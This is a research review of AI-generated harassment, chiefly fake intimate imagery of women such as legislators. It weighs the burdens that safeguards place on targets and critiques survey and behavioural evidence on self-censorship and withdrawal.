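# When AI safety protections shift their costs onto the people they protect

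## Generated harassment, the safeguards against it, and the costs they create

Generated harassment is abuse of a particular person with AI-made images, video, audio or text. Its best-documented form is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude images, real or AI-made, that someone creates or shares without the consent of the person shown. Generated harassment also takes other forms. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) reports that when the Australian group Collective Shout campaigned against rape-themed video games, harassers sent its campaigner Caitlin Roper a fake sexual video of herself and AI-generated images of her torture and murder. They also published home addresses and phone numbers.

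The target is the person being harassed. A safeguard is any rule, tool, filter, procedure or piece of official advice meant to prevent or reduce the abuse. Many safeguards work only after the target takes down photos, blocks accounts, searches for copies or files reports. These safeguards may still be worth having, but they burden the person they are meant to protect, and counts of images removed or accounts blocked don't measure that burden.

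### How little the tools need

A nudify tool is an app, site or chatbot function that turns an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that the user needs only one photo, a few minutes and no technical skill. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere* describes a case in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in which a student used a class photo to make fake nudes of a girl.

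Building a model of one person, which can then produce any number of pictures of her, takes more material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that it requires about 20 images, 15 minutes and a home computer with a strong graphics card. The study found almost 35,000 such models that anyone could download, and of the 2,000 it examined closely, 96% depicted women.

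Posting fewer photos gives a woman only partial protection, because a dedicated model takes twenty photos to build and a nudify tool needs only one. If she cuts her public photos from two hundred to five, the dedicated model becomes harder to build, but the nudify tool still works.

### Who is targeted

Nobody has good figures on these harms for the general population. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that harms of this kind are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited. Prevalence is easier to measure among legislators because the full list of their names is public.

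*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reports a July 2026 search for 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments on 160 web domains known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity images or covert photos of women. It found 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjustment for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, the odds for women were 33 times those for men. Women in senior office were more likely to appear than their junior colleagues. As a check, Shultz ran the same search on 100 invented names, and none produced a result except seven that happened to match real adult performers.

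*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a second count, which covered all 720 members of the European Parliament and a longer list of 200 domains. It found 46 women, roughly one in six of the female members, and four men.

These headline numbers include politicians who had no fake online. In the national count, only 38 of the 147 politicians had a live fake, as Rochel (2026) notes in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*. In the European Parliament the number was eight, all women, which is closer to one woman in 35 than one in six. Many of the others appeared on what the researchers call gateway pages, which set a politician's portrait and biography beside a link to a nudify tool. For others the search found only leftover records, some of which may never have pointed to a real image. The counts also miss fakes that are shared in private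 chats, posted on sites outside the list, or made on a home computer and never posted. Neither overcounting nor undercounting easily explains a sex difference this large, but the number of politicians affected is much less certain.

It is also unclear whether laws reduce exposure. In the 27-country count, exposure was no lower in countries with deepfake laws. An earlier post by Shultz, also titled *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, had reported lower exposure under such laws in a preliminary sample of about 2,200 legislators from eight democracies. The later count is larger and deserves more weight, but neither can show whether the laws caused any difference.

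### The path of one fake image

Suppose someone takes a member of parliament's official portrait, runs it through a nudify tool they found through an advert or an app store, and posts the result. Other people view and share it, and eventually the woman in the portrait hears of it. A safeguard is possible at each of these steps.

| Point on the path | Possible safeguard | Who must act for it to work |
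|---|---|---|
| Source photo | Not posting it, taking it down, or using a likeness control (a setting or registry that limits AI use of a face, voice or photos) | The target, or whoever publishes photos of her |
| Generator | Keeping sexual images out of training data; refusing requests to undress people | The developer of the model or tool |
| Distribution of the tool | Dropping it from app stores, adverts and search results; cutting off hosting and payments | App stores, advertising platforms, search engines, web hosts, payment companies |
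| Hosting platform | Scanning uploads; removing the image after a report | The platform, often only once the target has found and reported the image |
| Audience | Declining to share; clearing search results; prosecuting people who spread the image | Viewers, search engines, police and prosecutors |
| Target | Blocking, muting, filtering, locking or closing accounts | The target |

At the first point, the member of parliament can do little. Shultz observes that holding office routinely requires publishing a portrait, and that this single picture is enough to generate the harassment.

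A company that makes or distributes a generator can, with one decision, protect many people who never hear of it. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count that gives some idea of the potential effect: 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could undress women in photos, and together they had more than 705 million downloads. An EU ban on nudify tools took effect on 2 December 2026. The weakness of acting at this stage is displacement, meaning that abuse moves to another site, tool or target instead of stopping. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to a rival site, Hugging Face.

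Most people expect protection from the hosting platform, which usually acts only after someone reports specific content, a procedure called notice and removal. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours from the report to remove it. Hash matching avoids some of the repeated reporting by comparing a digital fingerprint of a known image with new uploads, so a platform can find copies without anyone sharing the image itself. It works only for images that someone has already fingerprinted, and a new fake made from the same portrait needs its own fingerprint.

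A case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, showed how much can depend on the target's own report. Two users reported an AI-made Instagram video that exposed a woman's underwear. One was a friend of the woman, who had already closed her account. Meta left the video up. According to InternetUA's *Правила не працюють* (2026), Meta later explained that it had no confirmation the video showed a real person, and that a report from the woman herself would have counted as proof of non-consent and led to removal. The Board ordered the video's removal and recommended that Meta presume non-consent in such cases and let users name friends or relatives who can report for them.

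People can still find traces of a deepfake site after it is gone. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that Shultz retrieved 47 of one site's records from Google's index more than a month after authorities seized it, although an ordinary search no longer brought them up. Prosecution can also depend on the victim. Italy made spreading deepfakes a crime in October 2025, but enforcement begins only when the victim complains.

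Lawmakers have mostly intervened late in this process. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 US state laws and found that five explicitly regulated technology companies or their products, while the great majority were aimed at individuals who make, request or spread the images. Shultz and colleagues make a related criticism of EU rules. They argue that the rules apply only after the harm, rely on the person targeted to find and report the content, and place the heaviest duties on very large platforms when most of the material is on small sites, often offshore.

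### Six kinds of burden

Burden here means everything a safeguard costs someone. It comes in six kinds, and one safeguard can impose several of them at once.

- Time. The EU right to have personal data erased works, where it works at all, one web address and one person at a time, so a politician with fakes on nine pages has nine requests to make and then has to check whether anyone acted on them.
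- Money. New York law lets a person seek a court order that forces a website to remove an intimate image for good. Somebody has to pay for the lawyer.
- Personal data. The woman in the Instagram case could have got the video down by telling Meta that she was the person in it, which means handing her identity to a company whose service she had left.
- Distress. To report a page, the target generally has to open it. Some of the gateway pages rate the women's bodies.
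- Lost participation. Schools in Australia and South Korea have let students take their photos out of the yearbook for fear of deepfakes. A girl who accepts is missing from the record of her own class.
- Wrongful blocking. A false positive is lawful or harmless content that a filter wrongly blocks or removes. If a filter looks for the words "deepfake porn" and deletes a politician's own post about what someone did to her, that post is a false positive.

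Companies also carry burdens, in staff, computing and lost revenue, and a fair comparison has to include them. Such different burdens are hard to add together.

### Two causes of silence

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or participation because they fear a consequence. With generated harassment, this fear can have two sources, which writers on the subject often treat as one.

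Sometimes the harassment itself silences people. MediaWell's *Image based abuse* recounts that the journalist Rana Ayyub reduced her public profile to protect her physical safety after a fake sexual video of her spread online. In an open letter that Rochel quotes, 119 members of the European Parliament warned that any young woman thinking of a political career must now reckon with such an attack. Women who only witness online misogyny also censor themselves or withdraw, according to Horizon's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* (2026).

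In other cases the safeguard itself, or official advice, causes the silence. In July 2026 the Australian and British governments warned about posting photos of children and young people, part of a wider run of official advice to parents, schools and sports teams. A club that stops publishing match photos because of such a warning gives something up, even if nobody has ever made a fake of any of its players. Ding and colleagues mention the yearbook option alongside women's retreat from online harassment, but it is closer to the club's case, because the protective measure itself removes the girl from view.

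Harassment lies behind both, since without it no government would have issued a warning, and that matters for blame. For deciding what to change, it is more useful to ask what would bring the missing person back. Rewriting a leaflet would have done nothing for Ayyub, but it might well bring back the club's photos.

The two causes also lead to different results when a safeguard is introduced. If harassment drives people offline, a safeguard that works should bring some of them back. If the safeguard itself drives them offline, more people will leave as its use spreads. The number of incidents may then fall too, because harassers have fewer photos to work with, and anyone who counts only incidents will record that as a success.

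The causes are hard to separate in practice, partly because researchers seldom ask about the second. For *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024) asked British adults where their fears of online harm came from. The listed answers included their own experience, friends' experiences, public figures and the media, but not official advice.

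### Safety work

The term "safety work", meaning the effort people put into avoiding abuse, comes from research on women in streets, parks and trains. The sociologist Liz Kelly introduced it in 2012, and *Contested gendered space* (Vera-Gray and Kelly, 2020) describes it in detail. Examples include changing the route home, choosing a bus seat carefully, and wearing headphones or sunglasses as a barrier against strangers. Women do most of this as a precaution, and after enough repetition it stops feeling like work. It still limits their freedom, and in a European survey of 42,000 women cited in the paper, almost half had restricted their movements for fear of gender-based violence.

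Vera-Gray and Kelly use the idea to revisit an old puzzle in criminology. Women report two or three times as much fear of crime as men, although crime statistics usually show them as victims less often. Under-reporting may explain part of the gap, and so may the omission of sexual harassment from the surveys. But Vera-Gray and Kelly add that the precautions may be working. Nobody can tell how often, because a successful precaution leaves no incident to record. In Vera-Gray's words, "Panic too much and you're paranoid; don't panic enough and you're to blame." A woman whose precaution succeeds looks as if she worried over nothing, and if it fails, people ask why she did not do more.

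Official safety advice can further restrict the people it is meant to protect. After a man murdered Eurydice Dixon in a Melbourne park in 2018, police told people to have more "situational awareness", though Dixon had texted her boyfriend that she was almost home.

Stevens and colleagues applied the term "safety work" to the internet, where it covers blocking, reporting, changing privacy settings and holding back from posting. Vera-Gray and Kelly distinguish safety work, which comes before violence, from "violence work", the labour of rebuilding a life afterwards. Tracking down copies of a fake image doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because it begins after the attack but is also safety work in that the target does it to keep the next person from seeing the image.

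## What surveys show about self-censorship

A post that someone decides not to write leaves no trace, so researchers usually have to count such posts by asking people about them. The percentage they get depends on the question's wording, how far back respondents are asked to think, the sample, and whether there is a comparison group to show what is normal.

These choices greatly affect even estimates of abuse, which is easier to remember than staying silent. UN Women's *How AI is exacerbating technology-facilitated violence against women and girls* (2026) reports that estimates of the prevalence of such violence range from 16 to 58% across studies. Two British surveys differ by an even larger factor on one form of it, image-based sexual abuse. In a survey of 2,000 women for the campaign groups Refuge and End Violence Against Women, covered in Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'*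 (2026), 18% reported some form of this abuse. When Stevens and colleagues surveyed British adults for the Alan Turing Institute in June 2023, 1.6% of the women reported being a direct target of it. But they asked only about the past year, while the 18% figure is given without a time limit. The difference in questions probably explains most of the gap, though the abuse may also have increased in the three years between the surveys.

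### Women in public roles

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey, commissioned by UN Women, of 641 women from 119 countries, mainly journalists, activists, human rights defenders and writers. Respondents selected all that applied from a list of possible reactions to the online violence they face. Overall, 41% reported self-censoring on social media and 19% at work. The rates were 50% and 26% among writers and other public communicators, 45% and 22% among journalists and media workers, and 43% and 20% among human rights defenders and activists.

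The rates for all three groups are higher than the overall figures, probably because a woman could name more than one profession. If women with two or three roles hold back more often, they raise the rate in every group they belong to.

The question has no recall period, and a ticked box doesn't show how much a woman holds back. Someone who once deleted a joke counts the same as the Indian environmental journalist who told the researchers about withdrawing from investigative reporting. The abuse in that case didn't depend on AI. Thousands of forwarded WhatsApp messages had called the journalist a traitor, and local right-wing activists had confronted members of the journalist's family.

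AI-generated harassment can explain only part of the 41%. Six per cent of the women, about 38, reported deepfakes or manipulated images of themselves, and some of those images may have been edited by hand. Even if all 38 self-censored on social media, they would make up only about one in seven of the roughly 260 women who did. A larger group, one in four, had experienced some AI-assisted abuse. Other women may self-censor because they expect a fake that nobody has made yet, but a question about violence they already experience is unlikely to identify them. Francesca Donner, who edits The Persistent, told UN Women that before running certain stories, journalists wonder whether they will be attacked for them.

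Recruitment also limits what the 41% can show. UN Women, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists sent the questionnaire through their own and partner organisations' networks between August and November 2025, and recipients passed it on (snowball sampling). Women who have had bad experiences online have more reason than others to open a questionnaire about online violence. Of 1,588 valid responses, Posetti and colleagues used only the 874 with answers to all the key questions. Respondents who stopped early may have had less to report, or found it too painful to continue. Posetti and colleagues say that the results are not generalizable, so the 41% can't be taken as the rate for women in public life.

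#### The rise since 2020

The survey's best-known trend is the rise in the share of women journalists who said they self-censored on social media because of online violence, from 30% in 2020 (of 714 surveyed) to 45% in 2025 (of 351). UN Women presents this rise of 15 percentage points as a relative increase of 50%.

Posetti and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference and found odds of less than one in a thousand. But the test assumes random samples, which neither survey used. The organisers reached two largely different groups of people through similar networks. They also invited back participants from 2020 who had agreed to help with further research, and online violence may well have affected those people most.

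Over the same period, the share of women journalists who had reported online violence to the police also rose, from 11% to 22%, and the share who had taken legal action rose from 8% to 14%. A sample with more badly affected women would raise all three figures, so they can't show whether the violence got worse. People may also be posting less for unrelated reasons. Le Conte, in *It's official*, connects the journalists' figure with a trend in active posting that Ofcom, the British media regulator, found in a survey of 7,533 UK adults. Some rise in self-censorship among women journalists is plausible, given how much cheaper the tools of abuse have become, but its size is very uncertain.

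#### What happened when women sought help

A quarter of the women had gone to the police, and 15% had taken legal action against a perpetrator, an employer or an enabler such as a platform. Human rights defenders and activists, a group that includes lawyers, had the highest rates of both, at 30% and 19%.

Of the women who went to the police, 10% said charges followed, and 27% said the police were reluctant or refused to investigate. Another 24% described treatment they saw as victim-blaming, such as questions about what they had done to trigger the abuse. An activist in France compiled a file on a harassment campaign so severe that a government minister had reported it to the prosecutor. The authorities dismissed her complaint without investigating.

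Of those who reported to the police, 24% said the police also made them feel responsible for their own protection, for instance by leaving social media, avoiding controversial subjects or taking a less visible job. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring self-censorship caused by official advice rather than by the harassment itself. The figure is based on about 40 women and doesn't show whether they followed the advice. Posetti and colleagues could use their existing data to check whether these women self-censor more than others who went to the police.

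In Lacroix's account of the survey, co-author Lea Hellmueller concludes that women are still much more likely to avoid abuse by self-censoring or quitting than to resist it by reporting it. The totals of 41% and 25% fit that view, although many women may have done both. Neither total measures the work involved. Deepfakes of the Filipino broadcaster Karen Davila include fake adverts for dubious health products. She told UN Women that she had hired lawyers, tracked the abusive posts and sent countless letters, but new accounts replaced the deleted ones.

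### Women and men compared

Posetti and colleagues also received answers from 210 men, but this report does not compare them with the women's answers. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the self-censorship is specific to women and how much is common among people with public roles.

Stevens and colleagues do compare women and men. They recruited 1,992 UK adults, including 1,010 women and 965 men, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Because participants came from a general research panel, a history of harassment probably had less influence on who took part.

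The researchers asked how comfortable people were with seven online activities. Only 23% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions, compared with 40% of men. The gap was similar for challenging content they disagreed with (22% and 40%) and a little smaller for expressing other opinions, such as views on the news, television or music (50% and 64%). If men like political argument more than women do, that might explain some of the first gap, but it is a weaker explanation for the last one. The figures also don't measure how often people do these things, since a woman can be uncomfortable posting about politics and do it anyway.

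#### The puzzle of photographs

In the survey, 23% of women and 23% of men were comfortable sharing photos of themselves. But 54% of women said fear of online harm made them less likely to do so, compared with 40% of men.

Both answers can be true. The first question measures how comfortable people are now, and the second is about how their behaviour compares with what they would do without the fear. Perhaps women would share more photos than men without the fear, and it brings them down to the same level. Or perhaps women are readier to name fear as the reason for a caution that men also practise. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but someone who looked only at the comfort figures would conclude that women give up no more than men do.

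#### Fear and experience

Women were more afraid than men of all 15 harms in the survey, including some that men experienced more often.

| Harm | Women targeted in past year | Men targeted in past year | Women who fear it | Men who fear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling | 10.9% | 22.4% | 47.2% | 28.5% |
| Threats of physical violence | 3.5% | 6.0% | 50.3% | 32.3% |
| Misogyny | 13.0% | 5.0% | 48.5% | 13.8% |
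| Image-based sexual abuse | 1.6% | 0.7% | 48.8% | 29.0% |

About 30 women feared image-based abuse for every one who reported being a target of it in the past year. This gap doesn't make the fear irrational, because a rare event can be devastating and one year is a short window. Stevens and colleagues suggest that the harms women face may be more threatening, or that women's precautions prevent some attacks, as Vera-Gray and Kelly argued about crime offline. Stevens and colleagues also can't rule out that women are more willing than men to admit fear.

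The figures on safety tools fit the idea of extra self-protection. Women were more likely than men to have used each of seven tools, such as limiting who can message them or tag them in posts, but the gaps were only about 4 to 11 percentage points, and most men do this kind of safety work too. The paper's wording can make the gaps sound larger. It reports that women were 94% more likely to have made an account private, when the shares were 88.9% of women and 80.5% of men. The 94% is a difference in odds. About eight women had made an account private for every one who hadn't, compared with about four men for every one who hadn't.

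Stevens and colleagues then tested whether each of 12 fears was linked to comfort with each of seven activities, running 84 analyses adjusted for gender, age and internet use. On average, people with a given fear had about 25% lower odds of feeling comfortable with a given activity. People who feared trolling were less comfortable expressing opinions but showed no clear difference in comfort with sharing photos of themselves. People who feared cyberstalking or doxing (having someone publish their private details) were less comfortable sharing photos.

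This pattern is modest evidence that people respond to specific dangers. If anxious people were uncomfortable with everything online, each fear should have been linked to discomfort with every activity. But with 84 analyses and the usual 5% threshold, about four links would appear by chance alone, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the fear or the discomfort came first.

### Evidence about AI-made images

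The Turing list included impersonation and image-based sexual abuse but had no separate entry for AI-made images. More specific evidence comes from *Make it Real*, a November 2025 report by the Rati Foundation and Tattle, an Indian civic technology group. The report is based on cases from the helpline the foundation runs in India for people facing online abuse.

StopVAW's *India* (2025) reports that about 10% of the cases involved AI-manipulated images. In Tattle's summary, 92% of the AI cases targeted women, compared with 72% for digitally manipulated content as a whole. In most cases of AI-made sexual content, the perpetrator had no previous connection to the target and used AI because he had no access to private pictures of her. This matters for self-censorship because a woman can't protect herself by being careful about whom she trusts with intimate photos, and can only control whether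 strangers can see her face.

StopVAW reports that Indian women are retreating from social media, avoiding cameras and replacing their profile pictures with illustrations. The evidence comes from what women and researchers say. DESIblitz, for example, quotes the researcher Rohini Lakshané as saying that the chilling effect is real and that the ease of misuse makes her extra cautious. Such accounts show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. Helpline figures don't measure it either, because people call a helpline about a problem they already have, and a student who replaces her photo with a cartoon after hearing about a classmate has no reason to call.

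YouGov's *End Violence Against Women Survey Results* (2026) found that 49% of 2,005 British adults thought AI had made it easier to harm women and girls online, 2% thought it had made it harder, and 21% thought it had made no difference because such harm was already easy. These opinions don't show what anyone has stopped posting. Posetti and colleagues asked whether women had experienced deepfakes and, separately, how they reacted to online violence in general. No large survey seems to have asked directly whether fear of AI-made images has changed what people share, so there is no reliable figure for the chilling effect of AI-generated harassment in particular.

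### What questionnaires miss

Surveys of self-censorship have trouble reaching people who have stopped speaking out entirely. This survivorship bias can even reverse the apparent trend. Suppose 40 of 100 women journalists hold back on social media, and 20 of those 40 leave the profession over the next year. A new survey of the remaining 80 would find 20 who hold back, or 25%. Self-censorship would seem to have fallen from 40%, although nobody had started to speak more freely.

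The Turing sample has this weakness because its participants had to be online to take part. The UN Women survey may have reached more people who had left, since its organisers worked through professional networks rather than social media accounts. One respondent, a journalist and community organiser, had resigned in December 2023 under the pressure of online abuse and was living on rice porridge. But former journalists who have also lost touch with their colleagues would be hard to find this way. Researchers who deliberately look for silenced people, as Horizon's did, can learn a lot about their experience but can't use such a sample to calculate how common silencing is.

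Surveys that rely on memory can undercount or overcount self-censorship. Online caution can become a habit, like the street precautions that Vera-Gray and Kelly describe. A woman who has avoided a subject for five years may no longer think of this as self-censorship, and so may not report it. Another may attribute a change to a memorable attack when it had more to do with a new job or a new baby.

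Zonta USA's *More than One in Four American Women Have Experienced Online Abuse* describes a January 2026 survey of 10,000 women, which was large enough to compare women who had experienced harassment with women who hadn't. Incogni's *Survey*, from a company that sells data-removal services, puts prevalence at a similar 27% and reports that the women who had experienced harassment were far more likely to self-censor or disengage. But the two groups probably differed from the start. Women who post often and on contentious subjects attract more abuse and also have more to hold back. Even after cutting their posts by half, they might still post more than everyone else.

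That example also shows why surveys can't measure what the public has lost. They count people who hold back, but nobody knows how many posts those people would otherwise have written, or about what. Some would have been trivial, and others might have been investigations. Researchers who use logged behaviour or experiments can at least observe how much people post under different conditions.

Another question is whether the harassment or a safeguard caused the change. Tech Times UK reports on "Jane", a British woman whose private photos hackers stole and posted online. Strangers left degrading comments, and one used her personal details to contact her. When she went to the police, an officer warned her that searching for where the pictures had been shared might break the law. The police gave her a safety leaflet and closed the case, and reopened it only after she hired lawyers. Jane has since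 moved more of her life offline.

On a questionnaire like UN Women's, Jane would tick the box for self-censorship in response to online violence. The hackers clearly started it, but the officer's warning and the leaflet may have contributed, and her answer wouldn't show whether they did. The Turing question about the sources of fear, to which 65% of women answered "the media", also had no option for official advice. Adding one would be easy. It would also help to ask about one recent decision, such as the last time in the past month that someone chose not to post a photo, and whether anyone had advised against posting it.

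## What behavioural records and experiments show about withdrawal

Platform records can show whether someone posts less after abuse, but not how much she would have posted without it. Researchers have to estimate that, and many of the potential errors in these studies come from that estimate.

A person's past activity is a misleading guide to how active she would have been without the abuse, because abuse tends to arrive when people are busiest. On Wikipedia, for example, editors are most active about 24 hours before they receive a toxic comment, probably because the comment is a reaction to something they did. Their activity would drop from that peak anyway. Comparing them with similar people who weren't abused helps, but people who attract abuse may differ in ways the records don't show. Random assignment would solve this problem, but researchers can't ethically assign people to be harassed,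 so most experiments show participants the abuse of somebody else.

### Wikipedia editors

Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed all 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. Every registered editor has a talk page, where others can leave messages. The researchers used Perspective, a program that scores text for abuse, to find toxic comments. For each editor who received a toxic comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after. They subtracted the change in active days among similarly active editors who received a non-toxic comment.

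Editors lost about 1.9 active days on the French edition, 1.2 on the English and Russian editions, half a day on the German and Spanish, and a third of a day on the Italian. The paper's abstract rounds the range to 0.5 to 2 days.

The average loss of 1.2 days in 100 is small, but it combines editors who carried on as before with editors who left for good. For example, if one editor in 25 would have been active on 30 of the next 100 days but quits, and the other 24 don't change, the average loss is 1.2 days.

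Newcomers are the most likely to leave, with or without abuse. On the English edition, 47% of editors stop after their first edit, but only 0.7% of those who reach 100 edits stop there. Editors who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than those who didn't. If that ratio holds for first edits on the English edition, about 29% of abused newcomers would continue instead of roughly 53%.

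Smirnov and colleagues estimate that the English edition lost a total of 265 "human-years". A human-year is 365 days with at least one edit, and correcting a comma counts as an edit, so the loss is much less than 265 years of full-time work.

The study's main weakness is that toxic comments often come out of a dispute. If other editors keep deleting a newcomer's paragraph and one of them calls her an idiot, she may leave more because of the deletions than the insult. Administrators may also have blocked some editors who drew insults, and in these data a block would look the same as leaving. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider conflict could explain part of the effect. A fairer comparison group would be editors who also had their work deleted but got a polite explanation.

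### Twitter users

Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022), in *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*, found much less sign of withdrawal. They randomly sampled 79,799 conversations from August and September 2021. In 10,953 of them, the person who started the conversation received a toxic reply. They compared these people with those who started the other 68,846.

| What the author did | Targets of toxic replies | Other authors |
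|---|---|---|
| Deactivated the account | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Made the account private | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Deleted the original post | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Replied in the conversation | 60.3% | 47.4% |
| Sent at least one toxic reply | 14.5% | 4.4% |

(The paper gives the first figure for targets as 1%, but also reports that 51 people deactivated their accounts, which is about 0.5%.) After adjustment for the size of the conversation, the author's following and other factors, toxic replies were not significantly linked to any of the first three outcomes.

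The higher reply rate may be a cause of the toxic replies rather than a defiant response to them. An author who answers her critics keeps the conversation going, which gives people more chances to insult her. Conversations with toxic replies were on average about three times as long as the others. In the adjusted analysis, authors replied less when a larger share of the replies directly under their post was toxic.

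The study also probably missed people who withdrew quickly. The researchers waited at least two days before collecting replies and dropped any conversation whose first tweet had disappeared by then. A woman who posted a photo, received insults and deleted it the same evening would therefore not be in the data. They checked for deactivated accounts and deleted posts about three days after the original tweet, but didn't measure how much people posted in the following weeks. The typical target had received toxic replies from only one person, which is far less than a harassment campaign.

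### Women candidates in Brazil

Koch, Ghawi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections*, report that abuse reduced posting. They followed 445 women candidates on Twitter, and software they trained to recognise misogyny in Portuguese flagged about 264,000 of 10 million tweets. For the 143 candidates who received at least five flagged tweets a week, the researchers compared the number of attacks in one week with the number of tweets the candidate posted in the next. When attacks rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the weekly numbers vary), a candidate's own tweets fell by 0.31 standard deviations the following week.

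However, this result comes from only 19.5% of the weeks. For each candidate, a program grouped similar weeks. The researchers treated the group with the fewest attacks and tweets as her normal behaviour, set it aside, and fitted a line to the remaining weeks.

That step can produce a negative slope even when attacks have no effect. Suppose a candidate tweets a lot in one week out of ten, whatever happened the week before, and suffers heavy attacks in one week out of ten. Over 100 weeks, the numbers would look like this:

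| | Few tweets the next week | Many tweets the next week |
|---|---|---|
| Few attacks | 81 | 9 |
| Many attacks | 9 | 1 |

She tweets a lot after 10% of the quiet weeks and 10% of the heavy ones, so her tweeting is unrelated to the attacks. Removing the 81 weeks with few attacks and few tweets leaves 19, close to the share that Koch and colleagues kept. She still tweets a lot after 10% of the heavy weeks, but now seems to do so after every quiet week. The attacks appear to silence her almost completely because the quiet weeks with few tweets are gone.

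Real weeks don't divide so neatly, so this example can't show how much of the 0.31 comes from the method. But the method would tend to give a negative slope even if attacks had no effect, which also weakens the finding that the slope was negative for 94% of candidates. The rule for choosing the normal weeks creates another problem, because each group of weeks left in the analysis averaged more tweets than the candidate's normal weeks and is therefore hard to read as weeks of silence.

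Koch and colleagues could check this by analysing all of the roughly 6,250 weekly observations and adjusting for each candidate's usual activity and the campaign calendar. Until someone does, the study is weak evidence of withdrawal. They also found that 30 candidates had deactivated, deleted, locked or suspended accounts after the campaign began. This might be a sign of silencing, but the study included no men to compare them with, so it can't show whether the number is unusual.

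### Legislators who stay in office

Jarman's *Toll of Trolls* matched about 14 million tweets sent to 1,247 US state legislators with their career choices up to 2023, and measured the hostility each legislator received in the six months before the deadline to register as a candidate. Women received nearly twice as much gender-based hostility as men, but the link between hostility and quitting was weaker among women.

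A legislator could run for re-election, run for a different office or quit. Women and men differed clearly only in the choice between a different office and quitting, and only about 9% of all decisions were to seek a different office. For the more common choice between re-election and quitting, the estimates are too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. Jarman reports that a simpler analysis, which compared running for any office with quitting, did support the main finding.

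Ambition may also explain some of the hostility. A woman preparing to run for Congress will probably attract more attention, and more abuse, before the deadline. Jarman adjusted for how often people mentioned each legislator, which should remove part of this problem.

Everyone in the data had already won an election. Jarman suggests that women who reach office are unusually tolerant of abuse because others, expecting it, never ran. The study also counts a woman as resilient if she keeps her seat, even if she has stopped talking about abortion or guns online. (It covers only legislators whose first names begin with A to I, because Twitter cut off access partway through an alphabetical download. This probably matters little, since the missing legislators had a similar mix of gender, party and race.)

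In Italy, by contrast, Daniele and colleagues (2023, cited by Koch and colleagues) found that women politicians who had been attacked were less likely than attacked men to stay in politics. Those attacks included offline violence, which may be harder to live with than hostile tweets.

### An experiment on who receives abuse

Yan and Bernhard (2023), in *The Silenced Text*, found an ethical way to vary how much abuse people receive. In 2018, volunteers for the progressive group NextGen America texted about 135,600 supporters, asking them to attend a rally or call their representative. The researchers randomly assigned each supporter to get an otherwise identical text from "Jessica", "Michael", "Taylor" or an unnamed volunteer.

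Texts sent under the name Jessica received about 4.1 offensive replies per 1,000, which was 2.74 more than texts sent under the name Michael. The average volunteer sent about 1,300 texts, and so would receive roughly five offensive replies as Jessica and two as Michael. Because only the name differed, this is strong evidence that people send more abuse to someone they think is a woman.

Yan and Bernhard report more "withdrawal" for Jessica, but they use the word for supporters who politely asked for no more texts. They didn't test whether volunteers gave up, so their paper isn't evidence that women withdraw.

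The experiment also shows how a safeguard can disadvantage the person it protects. NextGen America sensibly required volunteers to stop contacting anyone who harassed them, but Jessica received more harassment, so the rule made her lose more contacts. Supporters still replied to her more often than to the others and agreed to more of her requests.

With a small change, this design would measure withdrawal among targets. Organisers could give each volunteer one name for the whole campaign and then count who signs up for the next campaign. The count would probably underestimate withdrawal, because abuse is likely easier to bear when the volunteers know the name isn't theirs.

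### Experiments on people who watch

Danish researchers randomly divided 2,000 adults into three groups. One saw no messages, one read mildly critical messages that people had sent to politicians on social media, and one read abusive messages, some of them threats. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their plans, such as whether they would vote, join a political discussion or run for office. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They expected the abuse to reduce participation, especially among women.

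Reading the abuse didn't make women or men less willing to do the 12 things on average. The experiment was large enough to suggest that even an average fall of 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. People who had read the abuse were slightly more willing to do four of the things, including signing a petition and writing to a politician, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The main weakness is that participants read only three messages and stated their intentions a few minutes later, and nobody checked what they went on to do.

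Reich and Bachl, in *Do Sexist Comments Hinder Participation in Online Political Discussions?*, ran a similar preregistered experiment with 750 German internet users in June 2020. Participants saw an online discussion of an article on parental leave that quoted a woman scientist. Some also saw three comments that questioned her competence because of her gender. These comments didn't make women or men less willing to join the discussion, but they made both more afraid of attacks or other sanctions for joining.

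So people can become more afraid without changing their plans. But this experiment could hardly have detected people going silent. Participants rated their chance of posting a comment at an average of 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the rating had little room to fall. The comments used in the experiment were also mild compared with what many women in politics receive.

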